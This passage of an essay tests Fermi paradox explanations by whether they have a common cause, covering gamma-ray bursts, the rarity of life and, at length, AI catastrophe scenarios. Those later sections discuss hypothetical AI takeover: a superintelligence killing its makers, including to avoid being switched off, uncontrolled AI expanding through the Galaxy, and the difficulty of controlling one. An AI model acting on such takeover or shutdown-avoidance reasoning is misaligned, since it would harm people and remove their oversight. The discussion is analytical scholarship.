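The damage may also be less lasting than Annis assumed. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, put the chance of a lethal burst at 95 percent within four kiloparsecs of the galactic center, but below 50 percent beyond ten kiloparsecs. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, used the same rates but asked when our ancestors would have been vulnerable. A burst is dangerous mainly because it destroys much of the ozone layer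 for about a decade and lets in ultraviolet light. Our ancestors lived in water until 350 to 375 million years ago, and later spent a very long period in burrows or active only at night. That leaves 100 to 200 million years of exposure out of the last 540 million.

With the longer of those figures, the high-risk zone shrinks to within 1.2 kiloparsecs of the galactic center and the moderate-risk zone ends at 5.5, well short of the Earth at about 8.5. Sade and colleagues conclude that bursts are unlikely to do much to resolve the Fermi paradox. Their estimate is based on one lineage on one planet, and other species' ancestors may have spent more time in sunlight. But they also estimate that evolution would recover from a burst within about 100 million years, a short delay in a galaxy billions of years old.

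Ćirković and Vukotić had anticipated some of this. They acknowledged the dispute about lethal distances and said that bursts represented any large-scale regulating mechanism. The 2007 paper lists others, including comet showers and climate changes as stars cross the Galaxy's spiral arms. The general model therefore remains possible, but it can't count as a hard solution until somebody identifies a mechanism that affects the whole Galaxy.

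Even a disaster that reset every planet at once would not guarantee that intelligent species emerged at the same time. If it happened 200 million years ago, a species that then evolved 10 percent faster than we did would have a lead of 20 million years. That is shorter than the 100 million years Annis allowed for settling the Galaxy, but about twice as long as Forgan's self-copying probes would need.

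### Is a rare origin of life hard or soft?

The same calculation applies to early filters as to late ones, but the requirement is stricter. If the Galaxy has 100 billion stars, then 99 percent confidence that no other civilization arises requires the chance per star to be about one in ten trillion. If the origin of life is the filter, nearly all of those 100 billion failures are separate events on separate worlds. Judged only by the number of separate events, this would be the softest solution of all.

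But the failures, unlike wars, all depend on the same chemistry. Sandberg and colleagues write the chance that life begins on a planet as 1 − e^(−λVt), where V is the volume of suitable material, t is the time available, and λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time. V and t vary from planet to planet, but chemistry makes λ the same wherever conditions are the same. Hart's objection that cultures change has no equivalent here, because molecules don't make choices.

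Chemical rates can also be extremely low. Sandberg and colleagues describe a model in which a protein finds its shape by random search, which would take far more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, but this selection could not happen before life began. No known social process blocks an outcome nearly as reliably as such low rates would.

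The claim that intelligence is rare is less secure. Hanson notes that some biologists regard human-style tool use as an accident that happened once. If they are right, the probability of intelligence depends on each biosphere's history as well as on chemistry, and it could vary a good deal between planets. On the scale from hard to soft, the claim probably belongs between the origin of life and nuclear war.

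The speed of evolution on Earth is limited evidence about these probabilities. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to open five locks by trial and error, which would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, we could exist only if every evolutionary step succeeded in time, so a step that took a few hundred million years may have been moderately difficult or nearly impossible.

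### Does uncertainty dissolve the paradox?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that this ignorance removes the paradox. They begin with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use each factor's average of 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time. This is again the effect of shared uncertainty, because each draw applies to every star at once.

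In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used their own estimates of the uncertainties, by far the largest of which concerns the origin of life. The average number of civilizations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They gave a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises the first to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. The low figures come from finding no signals among 1,000 nearby stars, and the high ones from the absence of any settlement here.

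None of this shows that we are alone, so the distinction between hard and soft solutions still matters if other civilizations exist. It also affects how strongly the silence counts as evidence against their existence. Sandberg and colleagues allow for the possibility that we have missed civilizations. If each one independently chooses not to communicate, that explanation for the silence soon becomes implausible as the number of observations grows. But if there is a probability s that some systematic reason keeps them all from being visible, the chance of silence is s plus (1 − s) times what it would otherwise be, which has the same form as the common-cause formula. More observations can't push it below s. A plausible hard solution would therefore weaken the case that we are alone, while a soft one would barely affect it.

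### What each kind of filter means for us

If life rarely begins, we have already passed the improbable step, and the silence is no reason to expect disaster. The phase transition hypothesis is also fairly good news, although it implies that we are not alone. Annis expected intelligent life to fill the Galaxy within another 100 million years, and Ćirković and Vukotić predict that simple life is common now.

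A technological ceiling would let us survive but keep us from building on a grand scale. Hanson similarly concludes that if interstellar travel is effectively impossible, we would have a good chance of survival but little prospect of leaving the solar system at any speed.

A late filter that destroys civilizations is much worse, and its being soft is not reassuring. Suppose again that all civilizations share the same p, and that every value of p was equally likely beforehand. If 1,000 civilizations have reached our stage and all have failed, the chance that the next one also fails is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 percent. After three failures, it is 80 percent. Hanson recommends taking extra care of ecosystems and building refuges where some people might survive a catastrophe. These precautions are sensible anyway, but if 1,000 civilizations have failed before us, some of them presumably took similar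 ones.

Hanson therefore regards most evidence of extraterrestrials as bad news. If simple life had arisen independently on Mars, for example, the origin of life would look easy and more of the filter might lie ahead. Sandberg and colleagues are less worried about the silence. In their model, the silence lowers the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median lifetime of civilizations by a factor of two at most. This result depends on our being very uncertain about the early steps, and they say it could change if that uncertainty fell below about seven orders of magnitude. Finding a second, independent origin of life in our solar system would remove much of that uncertainty.

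## Applying the test to explanations that blame AI

Forgan puts artificial intelligence (AI) among the catastrophist solutions, in a chapter titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Singularity* (chapter 15). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines start to improve themselves and soon far surpass their makers. The chapter begins with some history of computing and AI, and its last three sections discuss whether the singularity is inevitable, what controls on AI are possible, and whether strong AI (roughly, a machine as generally intelligent as a human) is likely.

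All three questions affect the capture probability p. If strong AI is impossible, it can't have silenced any civilization. If it is possible but not inevitable, some civilizations may never build it, and if controls can work, some will build it safely. Suppose one civilization in ten keeps its AI under control and goes on to expand. Then p can't exceed 0.9, and the chance that 1,000 civilizations all fall silent is practically zero.

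What the AI does afterwards also matters. It might perish with its makers, replace them and carry on, survive but keep quiet, or spread so early that nobody else had a chance to evolve. These four explanations of the silence do very differently on the test.

### AI that leaves nothing behind

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI ends civilizations before they can settle other planets. In one scenario, rival groups could build AI into their weapons, and its speed could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its AI. In a second, later scenario, an artificial superintelligence might regard its makers as a waste of energy and space and eliminate them, for instance with an engineered virus.

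Garrett's argument depends on timing. A civilization spread over several planets could lose one to AI and learn from the disaster. But he thinks superintelligence may be only a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or centuries. He expects the same mismatch in "all emerging technical civilizations", which would then communicate for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values in the Drake equation, a new civilization appears about once a century, so only one or two would exist now.

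N must include past civilizations, as it did for the zoo hypothesis, and not just the one or two that exist now. If one civilization arises per century, 100 million arise over ten billion years. For 99 percent confidence that none of them escaped, each one's chance of escape would have to be about one in ten billion. Exceptions matter even if we only want to explain the lack of radio signals. Suppose 99 percent of civilizations die after 200 years and the other 1 percent transmit for a million years. The average lifetime is then about 10,000 years, so about 100 civilizations should be transmitting now, nearly all of them exceptions.

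Of Garrett's two mechanisms, nuclear war might leave nothing active, but the virus leaves a superintelligence in charge of a planet. He concedes that a machine civilization would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the Galaxy. He then treats the absence of any such civilization as further support for a filter, although that absence is what he needs to explain. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same problem, and questions how Garrett can call it "probable" that all civilizations will misjudge AI when our own outlook is the only one we know.

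*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter is irrelevant to the paradox if it strikes after a civilization has self-copying probes, and that such probes need AI to function. An AI disaster that explains the paradox therefore has to happen in the narrow window when AI is good enough to be dangerous but not yet good enough to run a probe.

Our own civilization may well pass through these stages in Garrett's order. Ivliev (2026) estimates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that we are 50 to 200 years from a space industry that could maintain and extend itself. But he also describes how closely AI and space technology have become linked. SpaceX unveiled a design for an orbital data center in June 2026 and plans a constellation of up to a million of them. These are still plans, but they make it harder to treat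 AI and spaceflight as developing separately. Another species, living on a small planet with a habitable neighbor, might have settled that neighbor before it had computers.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, describes a gentler way for a civilization to leave nothing active. Its population shrinks until the species dies out, and its machines, which never became conscious, stop working. This explanation requires every species to dwindle away and every machine to stop, but a probe wouldn't have to be conscious to keep copying itself.

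All of these are soft solutions as they stand. Users of the forum LessWrong debated whether a soft solution can resolve the paradox. Raiden (2016), in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggested that most badly designed AIs are unstable, and that some become powerful enough to destroy their civilization and themselves. Another user, turchin, replied that a real solution must work in "ALL instances", and found it implausible that 100,000 AIs would all fall into the same trap before any of them launched a probe. Raiden answered that a solution only has to work often enough that our observations are not incredibly unlikely.

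Raiden is right that an explanation doesn't have to make the silence certain. But that makes little difference with numbers this large. For an even chance that none of 100,000 AIs launches a probe, each one's chance of doing so must be about seven in a million. If we accept a 5 percent chance of silence, each AI's chance can still be only about 30 in a million.

### AI that outlives its makers

In the second explanation, the AI takes over and survives. That removes the original species but leaves a civilization of machines, and we don't see any of those either. Gregory Lewis develops this point in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, starting from Hanson's remark that a hostile superintelligence "should be visible". Such an AI would itself be the expanding, lasting life whose absence the Great Filter has to explain.

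Lewis concludes that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less we should believe that expanding AI is the main danger there. Conversely, if we are confident that expanding AI is the main danger ahead, most of the filter is probably behind us. Neither conclusion implies that AI is safe. Civilizations could be so rare that ours is the first to face the problem, and we could still fail. Some people who expect an AI takeover also expect the AI to spread. For example, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a story in which an AI expands for hundreds of millions of years and may eventually meet aliens.

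Replacement therefore explains the silence only if no AI that outlives its makers ever does anything we would notice. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, observed that this explanation merely swaps a "super-convergence" among biological civilizations for one among robotic ones. Another commenter imagined an AI with the limited goal of keeping everyone on Earth happy for as long as the Sun lasts. It could meet that goal by drugging everybody, blowing up the Sun and shutting down. The reply was that an AI trying to maximize its chance of success would still have a reason to send out probes that need few resources, in case something went wrong.

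The Earth scientist Craig Walton argues in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that it is contrived to suppose an AI would be aggressive enough to exterminate its makers but never leave home. He concludes that either such events also kill the machines, or we are the first to get this far. His argument seems right for an AI that kills to obtain resources. It's less clear for one that kills by accident or to avoid being switched off, but there would have to be a reason why every AI was one of those kinds.

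### AI that stays quiet

Several authors have tried to give such a reason. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (2024), the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that machines won't be subject to natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". But the explanation requires that hardly any of them are, and "need not" is too weak to establish that. Walton also doubts that machines would escape natural selection, because those that copy themselves under different local conditions, too far apart to keep their information identical, would vary and compete much as organisms do.

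*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) is the most direct attempt to find a common cause. Vallstrom, who was still revising the paper in November 2026, expects old societies to give way to super-AIs and argues that two pressures act on all of them, one of which is diminishing returns. By his definition, a benefit has diminishing returns if it eventually grows no faster than the square root, the cube root or any higher root of the resources used. Logarithmic growth meets this definition, and he cites findings that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income.

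The other pressure is cooperation. A hunter who shares a lucky haul gives up food she has little use for and gets help when her luck fails, so sharing tends to spread. Vallstrom expects the same of AIs, and suggests all super-AIs may behave alike "because of things they have in common". If he is right, his explanation would be a hard solution. He also thinks civilizations that cooperate this well would avoid destroying themselves by war or pollution, which conflicts with Garrett's explanation, in which nobody cooperates well enough to control AI.

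Neither pressure seems strong enough. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of resources brings the same benefit, and going from one star to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings. Whether those doublings are worthwhile depends on the effort required, which could be tiny for a civilization that launches one self-copying probe. Vallstrom himself calculates that probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the Galaxy in about 500,000 years. Returns also depend on an AI's goals, and an AI that values each additional copy of something as much as the last has no diminishing returns. The first AI in a galaxy also has no partners to punish it for being selfish.

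Vallstrom's own evidence on language models is mixed too. He cites an experiment on three models from 2024, all produced by one species within a few months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly cooperated, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated weakly and GPT-4o failed to cooperate.

Ivliev argues against any universal decision to stay at home. He is answering the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who proposed in May 2026 that civilizations will hand their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI will see no point in expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but says that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wants to preserve life or knowledge has a good reason to keep backups around other stars. He writes the condition as

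pV > c

where p is, for this formula only, the chance per billion years of a catastrophe at home, V is the value the civilization places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. He calculates that a ten-kilogram probe at 1 percent of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which is roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer of space near the Earth in nine hours. The formula leaves out the danger that the probes themselves might run wild. Ivliev handles that separately by proposing limits on their replication, though a very cautious AI might still refuse.

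Ivliev's argument needs only some civilizations to accept the bargain, and he regards universal refusal as a strong assumption. Wright and colleagues make the same objection when they describe the "monocultural fallacy." Ivliev concludes instead that no old civilization within reach of us ever built a self-extending industry in space. This conclusion doesn't require universal restraint, but it leaves open what stopped them. The rarity of life or intelligence would be a sufficient explanation. If civilizations are common, he needs a reason why they all failed before building such an industry, and his solution is then as soft as Garrett's.

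Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, has since offered an explanation in which civilizations survive but AI speeds up their technology until we can no longer detect it. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, a civilization is detectable for

τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max/K_min)

where K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest levels of technology that we can detect. Garrett takes the ratio between them as a million. If technology doubles every five years, the window lasts about 100 years, and if it doubles every year, about 20. He expects α to vary widely with biology, culture and the design of the AI, so the explanation is soft. But it copes with exceptions better than most soft solutions do. A slow civilization whose technology doubles once a century stays detectable for about 2,000 years, which adds little to the number we should hear from. The trouble comes if any of them travels,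 since undetectable radio doesn't explain why nobody settled here.

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a LessWrong post, argues that biological populations can't restrain themselves for long, but that a dominant AI could have stable preferences and enforce them. That would answer the part of Hart's objection about cultures changing, at least within each civilization. It doesn't explain why AIs built on different planets would all prefer to stay small.

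### An AI that got there first

The fourth explanation needs only one expanding civilization. Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposes that the first life to reach interstellar travel eliminates all its competitors, though not necessarily on purpose. Berezin compares this life to a construction crew that destroys an anthill without caring about the ants. Restraint by most civilizations wouldn't prevent this, because a single rogue AI could fill a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself.

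Like Brin's deadly probes, Berezin's explanation does well on the second and third steps of the test. It has one cause, and it still works if some civilizations are peaceful. Berezin explains our own survival by the anthropic principle, which here means that observers can find themselves only in places where they were able to exist. If an earlier expander had come through, we wouldn't be here. He concludes that we must be the first, and he expects our expansion to wipe out everybody else.

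But we don't seem to be early, since most Earth-like planets in the Galaxy are probably older than ours. If ten other planets were each going to produce an expanding civilization, and each took as long as the Earth, the chance that all ten formed after the Earth is less than one in a thousand. Evolution surely runs at different speeds on different planets, which eases the problem. Even so, the explanation works best when very few civilizations would ever have arisen, and in that case their rarity already explains most of the silence.

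*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a 2023 LessWrong post about existential risk (X-risk), takes the idea further by supposing that a hostile AI can travel faster than light and so conquers the entire universe soon after it is built. Nobody is left to observe the universe after that, so any observers must be the first civilization or very close to it, and they see an empty sky. The author admits that faster-than-light travel may be impossible, the universe may be too large to fill, and AI may not destroy us. The author adds that in an extremely large universe, we could be the first civilization this late only if the Great Filter were implausibly strong.

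An AI might arrive unseen without travelling faster than light. In the comments on Lewis's post, one reader calculated that probes crossing the Galaxy at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years after the first light that revealed them. Young civilizations would then see empty skies until shortly before the probes arrived. Another reader replied that most civilizations that see empty skies would still have arisen much earlier than ours, before the expanders had taken the available planets.

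These solutions are hard, but that doesn't make them likely. The version with faster-than-light travel depends on physics nobody has evidence for, and both versions fit poorly with how late we arrived.

### Do all builders of AI face the same trap?

Defenders of the first three explanations can answer the charge of softness by arguing that AI may fail everywhere for the same reasons. Garrett points out that countries that adopt AI early gain an advantage over rivals, so some will be tempted to bend any rules. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that large-scale work in space needs enormous computing power, and that anyone with that much will build general AI first because its benefits come sooner. Controlling a superintelligence may also be equally difficult for every species. Raiden contrasts this with nuclear war, which a peaceful species could avoid, whereas a species that behaved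 well in every other respect could "still get AI wrong".

This is a better case for a common cause than the nuclear one, because physics makes nuclear weapons possible but doesn't determine whether a civilization uses them. If controlling a superintelligence is impossible, or nearly so, that may be a fact about computation that would hold on every planet. The incentives to build one are less likely to be universal, because they depend on how societies are organized. James Miller, another participant in the LessWrong exchange, noted that many humans already fear AI and that other species might decide not to build it. He imagined a planet under one ruler with a lifespan of a thousand years, who could ban the research. Miller thought a filter was more likely to be something that nobody fears. Raiden suggested that AI could still be a filter if a complicated proof of safety persuaded most researchers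 but had a well-hidden flaw.

To turn an AI catastrophe into a hard explanation of the silence, its defenders would have to show four things:

1. Practically every technological species builds a dangerous AI, including those with no rival nations or with a strong fear of it.
2. The difficulty of control lies in the problem itself, so that a more patient or differently built species would fail too.
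3. The failure comes before anyone launches a self-copying probe or founds a settlement that can survive alone.
4. The AI then stops, or stays hidden, for a reason that applies to every design.

The argument from shared incentives and difficulty mostly supports the first two conditions. These explain why the makers disappear, but an uncontrolled AI could still expand. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that nobody can control a superintelligence and, if so, a 10 percent chance that every such AI destroys itself before it spreads. Even if we grant the first and third conditions, there is only a 1 percent chance that this common cause guarantees silence. Raiden suggested that unstable AIs of different designs might converge on similar self-destructive behavior, which would meet the fourth condition, but gave no evidence that they do.

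Experiments could help a little. The explanation would become harder if AIs built on very different principles kept failing in the same way, and softer if some designs proved easy to control. Present systems are a poor sample because, as Vallstrom notes, the cooperative behavior of language models reflects the human writing they learned from. Even if they all behaved alike, they might have learned to do so from that writing.

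Humanity is also only one case, and its outcome is still unknown. We haven't lost control of a superintelligence or shown that we can control one, and Ivliev notes that nothing we have built can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth. Even if a disaster happened here, an outside observer would learn fairly little from it. On the earlier assumption that all civilizations share one unknown p, a single failure raises the probability of failure for the next civilization from one-half to two-thirds.
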